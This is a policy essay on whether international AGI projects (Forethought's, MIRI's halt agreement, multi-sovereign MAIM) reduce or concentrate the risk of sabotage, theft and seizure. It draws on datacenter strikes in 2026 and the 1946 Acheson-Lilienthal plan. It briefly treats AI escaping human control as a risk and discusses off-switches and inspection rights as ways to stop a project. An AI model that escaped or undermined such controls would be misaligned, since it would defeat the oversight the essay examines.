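A project of the United States and its allies would alarm China almost as much as a purely American one. The chance of a Chinese attack would therefore be about the same, and the threat of sabotage would give Washington little extra reason to choose the alliance. Attacking datacenters in Germany or Japan would make enemies of more countries, which might discourage Beijing. But Beijing would also have more to fear from the joint project, because it would be richer and further ahead. Forethought proposes inviting China to join later, but leaves it out of the founding group on the presumption that the United States would refuse to include it.

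A joint project between the United States and China would remove the most capable attacker but leave Russia as a threat. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. A small share of the benefits would be enough to make up for Russia's own chance of winning a race, but Russia would also want strong security guarantees, for which money is a poor substitute.

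The two members would also have to watch each other, since either could leave with what it had learned. Delaney warns that without good verification, each would feel pressure to break the deal first. They would have to watch other developers too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped their own programmes without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with them in a couple of years.

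A project made up only of middle powers would at first give nobody much reason to attack it. Both superpowers would probably prefer to steal anything useful. If the project neared the frontier, they might see it as a threat, although Britain or France could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. The greater weakness is that the American and Chinese programmes would continue, and each might still sabotage the other.

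With nearly every state inside, few outsiders would be left to attack, and most would lack the chips to race. The danger would instead come from members. A member that thought others had taken control could use its own staff to sabotage the work, which is easier than breaking in. Delaney notes that if a state merely claimed to have hidden malicious code in a rival's training run, the rival might not trust its own model for military use. Such a claim would be hard to dismiss in a project with staff from a hundred countries.

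Joining a project would not remove a government's fear that the AI itself will escape control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists this loss of control among the three main dangers of racing to AGI. A government with this fear could attack a project it partly owned, and no benefit share would compensate it for the danger. It would care more about how cautiously the project worked than about who belonged to it.

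If sabotage is the main concern, the case for including both the United States and China is strong, though that membership is probably also the hardest to negotiate. Their project would be safer still if it offered Russia and the other nuclear powers inspection rights and partial control of an off-switch.

### Between the announcement and the first model

Governments would have to announce a joint project long before it could build anything. In May 1950, for example, France proposed the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority. Its institutions started work in the summer of 1952. Forethought's plan would probably need several rounds of talks, because the smaller founders would form a coalition, bargain with Washington and then invite everyone else.

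In the project's early years, rivals would know what it was for and roughly how long they had to stop it. The project would not yet have paid anyone a share or finished securing its datacenters. An attack would therefore be most likely to succeed in this period, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

A rival deciding whether to attack now or wait would compare how fast its estimate of the risk of domination might rise with how fast its chance of a successful attack would fall. Suppose the rival sees a 2% risk today, and an attack has a 50% chance of success. Attacking would remove one percentage point of that risk. If the rival waits for better evidence and comes to see an 8% risk, but improved security has cut its chance of success to 10%, attacking would remove only 0.8 points.

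Misjudgement is also likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger. Either may enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already compromised its computers. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to use force.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. They note that in 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If nine allies announced such a programme together, they could provoke Beijing about as much as Washington would by announcing one alone.

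Forethought's schedule makes this worse. Forethought wants the project to pay for much larger training runs fairly soon, because it thinks governments will find it harder to outspend everyone else as the largest runs become more expensive. That may be true, but announcing record training runs before offering outsiders anything would give them the most reason to act against the project.

It would be safer to pause first and build later, as Finke and Scher and colleagues suggest. Rivals would not have to fear that a competitor was pulling ahead while diplomats worked out the project's rules. If governments would not accept a pause, the founders could at least approach China before the announcement, admit foreign inspectors from the start, and keep training runs at their current size until the first payments had gone out. The project would lose some of its lead by doing this. Secrecy would avoid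 giving rivals a deadline, but it would probably fail at this scale, and a rival that discovered the project would assume the worst.

### Force under the MIRI agreement

A joint project also needs a way to stop states that break their promise not to race. The only penalty stated in Forethought's draft is the loss of trade and benefits. MIRI's draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, by contrast, sets out when states may use force.

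Under the agreement's rules on "Protective Actions", a state may act if it has credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. It may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a datacenter. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The state must publish its reasons, name the target and say what would make the state stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate if the action stays within these limits, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards.

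Scher and colleagues think stating these rules openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. The rules also apply to countries outside the agreement. They would protect an authorised joint project from secret rivals, but if nine allies began to build AGI during the halt without authorisation, any party could claim the right to stop them.

The weakest part of the scheme is that the attacker judges the evidence, much of which would be secret. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. The review would come after the damage, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, the two states most likely to attack or to face an accusation. Countries outside the agreement would have made no promise not to retaliate. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article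 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run counts as one.

Threats of force are also least credible against the states that matter most, because those states have nuclear weapons. MIRI acknowledges that a state might dash for superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Other states that doubted they could stop it might then abandon the agreement and join the race.

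MIRI proposes making it difficult for a state to race after leaving. Before leaving, a state must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and others may still attack it if it races afterwards. These terms are safer for everyone else than the four months' notice in Finke's proposal, but a state determined to race would have little reason to follow them.

MIRI proposes attracting members by offering access to the coalition's computing clusters for useful applications, and technical help for poorer countries. The coalition could provide these benefits without anyone building AGI. This would suit states that mainly want to use AI, and they would not have to wait for benefits that are due only after power has shifted.

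### Multi-sovereign MAIM

A 2026 proposal called multi-sovereign MAIM would give members of a joint project the power to stop it. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few remote sites and develop advanced AI there. It would monitor how members used the models and share the resulting technology among them. As the situation became safer, members would regain control of more computing power, under quotas based on population and need.

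The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. A large minority of members (30%, for example) could also pause AI progress or switch off the computers. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could destroy the organisation's sites on its own.

This removes the conflict in Forethought's good-standing rule, because a state could receive the benefits without giving up its deterrent. It also fits the supervised path that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. But it would require the United States and China to hand over most of their advantage in computing power, and the US government has opposed far weaker international bodies.

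The 30% threshold is also open to abuse, since any 30 states in an organisation of 100 could demand concessions in return for leaving the machines on. A higher threshold would make this harder, but would also help a majority protect a dangerous project. The right to attack would be unequal in practice, because few members have missiles that could reach a remote site in another country. Leaving sites open to attack by members would also expose them to attack by others.

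Reaching this arrangement is more dangerous than the arrangement itself. France, Britain and other European states would form an early coalition and warn all countries, including the United States, that they might intervene against advanced AI built outside a cooperative framework. They would begin with measures such as market restrictions and could escalate to cyberattacks and then missile strikes. The argument that a conventional strike need not lead to nuclear war relies partly on the example of Ukraine, which has hit targets inside Russia without a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already fighting a war that Russia had started, whereas France would be attacking its most powerful ally.

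Some of the conditions for intervention are deliberately vague, such as "insufficient transparency over compute usage". This leaves the proposal open to MIRI's objection to unclear red lines, because a government that wanted to comply would not know how much transparency was enough. The proposal's author is also unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

The author expects that even after AGI, a country such as the United States would need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage, because defeating a nuclear deterrent is much harder than maintaining one. If so, states that had accepted a benefit share could still enforce it for several years and would have less reason to attack while the project was being set up. If an intelligence explosion made the advantage possible within months, they would have to decide whether to attack before they knew whether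 the project would keep its promises.

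## Whether a joint project removes targets or concentrates them

A state attacks an AI project only if it has both a motive and an opportunity. A joint project can reduce the number of states with a motive, mainly by turning rivals into members. But it also combines work that several countries would have done separately into one organisation, so any state that is still hostile has a single, much more important target.

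Suppose three countries run separate projects, and each project has a 30% chance of being lost to sabotage. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 2.7%. If the countries merge their projects and having fewer enemies cuts the risk to 15%, each country is half as likely to lose its project, but the chance that no country has a working project rises from 2.7% to 15%.

Someone who mainly fears a race might accept the destruction of the joint project, since a wrecked project builds nothing dangerous. Its destruction would be much worse for states that gave up their own programmes for a benefit share, because no other frontier project would be left to supply them.

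A joint project faces theft and seizure as well as sabotage. A thief who copies the model weights leaves the project running but creates a competitor. A host government that seizes the datacenters in its territory gets both the machines and the model, and may need only a court order to do so. Protecting the project against one of these dangers can make another worse.

### The odds for sites, copies and switches

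Suppose a project has a 30% chance of losing any given site, and losses at different sites are independent. With one site, it fails 30% of the time. With five sites that must all work, it fails 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). If any three of the five are enough, it fails only 16% of the time. Spreading the project across five sites can therefore nearly triple the risk of failure or nearly halve it, depending on whether the project can continue without the sites it loses.

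Spare sites are expensive. A project that can finish on time with three of its five sites has bought two-thirds more computing power than it needs. If a project has no spare capacity, losing two of its five sites makes the remaining work take two-thirds longer.

Each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one. If each of five full copies independently has a 5% chance of leaking, there is a 23% chance that at least one leaks.

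Off-switches have the same problem. If each of nine founders has a switch that can shut down the whole project alone, and each switch has an independent 3% chance of being misused or compromised, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 24%. Requiring several founders to act together would lower that chance.

These probabilities are invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic. A country at war may attack several sites in the same week. Sites that run the same software share its flaws, and neighbouring sites may share a power grid. Attackers also plan around the defences, so a state that knows the project can survive losing two sites will prepare to hit three or not attack at all.

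The table shows what happens when some of the risk comes from events that affect every site, copy or switch at once.

| Design | All risks independent | Two-thirds of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One site | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Five sites, all essential | 83% | 59% | 30% |
| Five sites, any three enough | 16% | 21% | 30% |
| Five full copies of the weights, any leak | 23% | 11% | 5% |
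| Nine switches, any wrongful shutdown | 24% | 11% | 3% |

The more risk the sites, copies or switches share, the closer each result is to the figure for a single one. Spare sites then help less, but extra copies and switches do less harm.

### Attacks on datacenters in 2026

In December 2025, Delaney described a missile strike on a rival's civilian datacenter as far outside accepted behaviour. Within a year Iran, Russia and Ukraine had all attacked datacenters, though all three were already at war.

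Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that in early March Iranian drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone landed close enough to an AWS facility in Bahrain to damage it. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign, and its targets included Gulf states with American bases.

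AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of datacenters separate enough for customers to keep working if one zone fails. In the Emirates, AWS permanently lost data stored only in one of its three zones. In Bahrain, the failure of a second zone in April took the whole region offline, and AWS could not recover data that customers had stored only there. Most customers had moved elsewhere by the time AWS announced the losses in September.

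Iran claimed in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates has since considered building datacenters underground.

Ukraine hit five Russian datacenters between 8 and 18 October. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that three belonged to the technology company Yandex, which had practised for the loss of one of its six datacenters and then had three hit in four days. Its plan might have been reasonable for accidents. If each of six sites had an independent 10% chance of an accidental shutdown, three or more would shut down only 1.6% of the time. But the Ukrainian strikes were not independent, because they were part of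 one campaign.

The five sites held about 11% of Russia's datacenter capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By mid-November their owners had restored most services, but Yandex had permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data. Full repairs could take up to six months, and a six-month delay would barely meet Delaney's standard for successful sabotage.

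The effect on Russian AI is less clear. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers. By mid-October, neither Yandex nor Sberbank, the bank that owned the fourth site, had said whether the strikes damaged any of these machines. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* adds that sanctions would make damaged chips slow to replace. Sberbank estimated that Russian models were already up to nine months behind the leaders.

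These attacks are good evidence that datacenters are easy to damage and that one enemy can hit several in quick succession. They are weaker evidence about an AGI project, which would presumably have better air defences than a commercial cloud service. Also, neither attacker said it was trying to prevent AGI. The strikes on Russia appeared to target its AI ambitions, but Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites.

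Ukraine limited its losses by storing critical data in allied European countries, while Russia requires companies to keep data inside the country. An AGI project could also store its weights abroad, which would save the model but not the chips needed to run it.

In the Gulf, Iran attacked American-owned datacenters within its reach, in countries that were not leading the war. An enemy of Forethought's project might likewise prefer to attack the half outside the United States, because those sites could be closer and an attack on American soil would be more likely to start a nuclear war. A government that offers to host a datacenter should weigh this danger against the benefits of membership.

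### How far training can spread

Whether a project could survive losing a site depends partly on how training works. In the usual method, groups of chips process different data, then average their adjustments to the model before the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, one set of adjustments is two terabytes. Sending that between sites every ten seconds would take a connection of 1.6 terabits per second, so it is much easier to keep the chips at one site.

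The largest companies can link datacenters with connections fast enough to spread a training run across them. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several datacenters in 2023. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that both could work on the same training run.

The sites can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. In tests on small models, this reduced communication by a factor of 500 with little or no loss of quality. The connection in the example above would then need to carry only about 3 gigabits per second on average.

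The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. Machines could join or leave during training, which a project under attack would need. But the run took only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The run shows that the method is possible, but it may not work as well for a frontier model.

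Methods like DiLoCo also require each site to hold a complete copy of the model. A project that could keep training after losing two of its five sites would therefore have five copies to protect. Engineers could instead divide the model so that no site held all of it, but then every site would be essential, and the sites would have to exchange data constantly. With the invented numbers above, keeping a full copy at each site gives a 16% risk of failure through sabotage and a 23% risk of a leak. Dividing the model removes the full copies but raises the risk of failure to 83%.

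### MAGIC, Forethought and MIRI

MAGIC's single site would be the easiest to guard against theft, but one successful attack could stop the whole project. Its suggested host, Singapore, is on good terms with both superpowers, which might reduce their motives to attack. However, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building datacenters far from civilians, which would not be possible in a city-state of about six million people. Singapore would also struggle to stop a major power from taking the site by force.

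A network of fewer than ten laboratories might be worse than a single laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues note that researchers would not have to move even if the hardware were brought to one place. Nine laboratories using one datacenter would be nearly as easy to stop as one laboratory, but would give a thief more people and connections to exploit. If each of the nine instead had its own copy of the weights, and each copy had an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 37%.

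The main uncertainty in Forethought's plan is whether the American half or the allied half could run the project alone. If each half has an independent 30% chance of being lost, the project fails 51% of the time when it needs both halves and 9% of the time when either is enough. Forethought does not specify which it intends. It divides the datacenters and gives founders kill switches mainly to stop the United States from taking control, so its choice of sites does little to protect against outside attacks.

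Dividing the encrypted weights among the nine founders would protect the stored file very well. A thief would need six of the nine parts, and if each part had an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of six leaking would be about one in a million. But this would not protect running copies, and two halves that could each work alone would need at least two running copies. A contractor could also leak the methods for building the model, much as a Urenco subcontractor's employee passed on centrifuge designs.

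The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would halt AGI development and gather all but the smallest clusters of chips in monitored facilities. Sabotaging these facilities would interrupt existing AI services, but there would be no AGI project to destroy. Theft would also matter less while the halt kept new models weak.

Seizure would be the greater danger, because a government that expelled the inspectors would already have many of its chips gathered in large datacenters, which would shorten its breakout time. An enemy could also learn from the register of sites where the chips were. Governments could reduce these problems by spreading chips over more facilities, but they would then need more inspectors.

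### The Acheson–Lilienthal plan

American officials considered the danger of seizure in detail in 1946. Secretary of State James Byrnes had appointed a committee, led by Under Secretary Dean Acheson, to develop a policy on international control of atomic energy. The committee consulted a board led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The board included Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the Manhattan Project. The board's plan appeared in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

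The board thought that inspections alone would probably fail, and that competition between countries was itself dangerous. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would control uranium and thorium supplies and own every plant that could make bomb material. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as research with radioactive tracers or running power reactors on fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. No government would then run dangerous plants that its rivals might fear or copy.

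A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The board did not expect international guards to stop it, since they could be "little more than a token". Instead, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. A host that seized those within its borders would then gain no lasting advantage, because other countries could use similar plants on their own soil.

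Seizure would also warn other countries, and the board estimated that the country responsible would need a year or more to make enough weapons to significantly affect a war. To preserve that delay, the Authority would keep stockpiles small and, where practical, dilute the material or treat it to make it unsuitable for bombs.

Host countries would benefit too. The dangerous plants would produce power as they made nuclear material, and the Authority could give that power to the host. The balance between countries would decide which of them got these plants, but each host could choose the location within its borders. Countries might bid for the safer power stations, which would let those with little coal, oil or water power offer more.

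The plan would have ended an American monopoly that the board expected to disappear within five to twenty years anyway. The United States would release its knowledge in stages and keep some of its plants throughout the transition. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that their country would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition, a prospect that Soviet leaders had good reason to find alarming.

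### How the Baruch version failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch's version, announced on 14 June 1946, added punishments for violations and barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

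Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before agreeing on a full system of control. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States had far more allies. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll.

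The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The talks deadlocked in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's rule on the veto made agreement harder, but the original plan might well have failed too. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs, and Stalin was already building one with the help of stolen American designs. Forethought's draft has a similar timing problem, because outsiders must stop frontier training before they receive most of the benefits.

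Nobody placed plants around the world as the board had proposed, so the 1946 argument for it has never been tested in practice.

### Whether the 1946 rule works for model weights

Datacenters, like the board's plants, are large, expensive and hard to move, and other governments would probably notice if a host seized one. Model weights are more like knowledge, which the board knew would spread more easily than plants. The board took comfort that a country would need many years of work to turn theoretical knowledge into weapons, but someone who stole an AGI's weights could skip that work.

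| What the 1946 plan relied on | Nuclear plants | AI datacenters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other countries have an equivalent | Similar plants on their own soil | Enough chips, and a full copy of the model |
| Everyone notices the breach | A seizure is obvious | A seizure is obvious, but copying may not be |
| There is time to respond | A year or more to make many weapons | Perhaps no delay if the finished model is already running |
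| The material is less dangerous | Small stockpiles, diluted where practical | Older or narrower models at most sites |

Under Forethought's proposal, the allies could keep their half of the datacenters running if the United States seized the other half, so a weaker balance between hosts could survive. But the allies would need a full copy of the model, which would raise the risk of theft. The United States would also have its private datacenters, so it would probably win the race that followed.

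The shorter time to respond is a more serious problem. In 1946, a year's warning could have let other governments arm themselves or organise a response. If a host seized an AGI that could already automate AI research, others might have only weeks before the gap became too large to close. Having equal datacenters on the day of the seizure would then protect them much less.

The rule would work better before AGI, when the project's main assets would be chips and partly trained models. A host that seized a datacenter would still need to finish the training, and other members could try to match it. The project could also keep its most capable model off most sites, as the board wanted to keep bomb material out of easily usable forms. Most hosts would then have less to seize, but the few sites that held the model would become more valuable targets.

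### Sites in rival countries

The 1946 board wanted to balance plants among the major powers, including the Soviet Union. Forethought would put every datacenter in a founding country, so neither China nor Russia would host one. A site in China could discourage China from attacking the project, because it would lose its use of that site if the attack led to the site's closure or destruction.

Suppose the United States and China each host half of a project and receive half of its value. If neither half works alone, a host that destroys the other's datacenters gets nothing, so it has no economic reason to attack. If each half can work alone, a successful attacker could take the whole value. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, attacking would have a higher expected value than keeping its half whenever the chance of success was above 50%.

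If each half of the project can run without the other, outsiders can't stop it by hitting one half, but its two hosts have a reason to attack each other. Fear of a wider war would still restrain them if both are nuclear powers. If the project needs both halves, neither host gains by attacking the other, but an outsider could stop the project by hitting either half, and each host could threaten to switch off its own half to get concessions.

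Hosting one of the project's datacenters would also do little to deter a government from attacking the project if it wanted to stop AGI altogether, because it might accept losing its own datacenter.

The Gulf attacks don't show whether a stake in a project deters a state from attacking it, because Iran had no stake in Amazon's datacenters. Ukraine's use of servers in allied countries suggests another form of protection, in which a project keeps its backups in countries that an attacker couldn't strike without starting another war. The founding countries in Forethought's proposal would already offer some of this protection, since most belong to NATO or have other defence agreements with the United States.

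The United States would be very unlikely to put half of an AGI project in China. It restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and a large site there would give the Chinese government better chips and a chance to copy the model. China might also refuse to admit the foreign staff and inspectors that the other members would demand.

A smaller step would be to let outside countries host datacenters that run older, well-tested models. Like the electricity in the 1946 plan, the datacenters would give the host something useful on its own territory. China already has good models, so it would gain less from the datacenters and lose less if an attack on the project ended the arrangement.

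The project could also invite Chinese scientists and inspectors to live near its main datacenters. Beijing would not want to kill its own citizens in a missile strike. It could call them home first, but a sudden departure would warn the other members that an attack might be coming.
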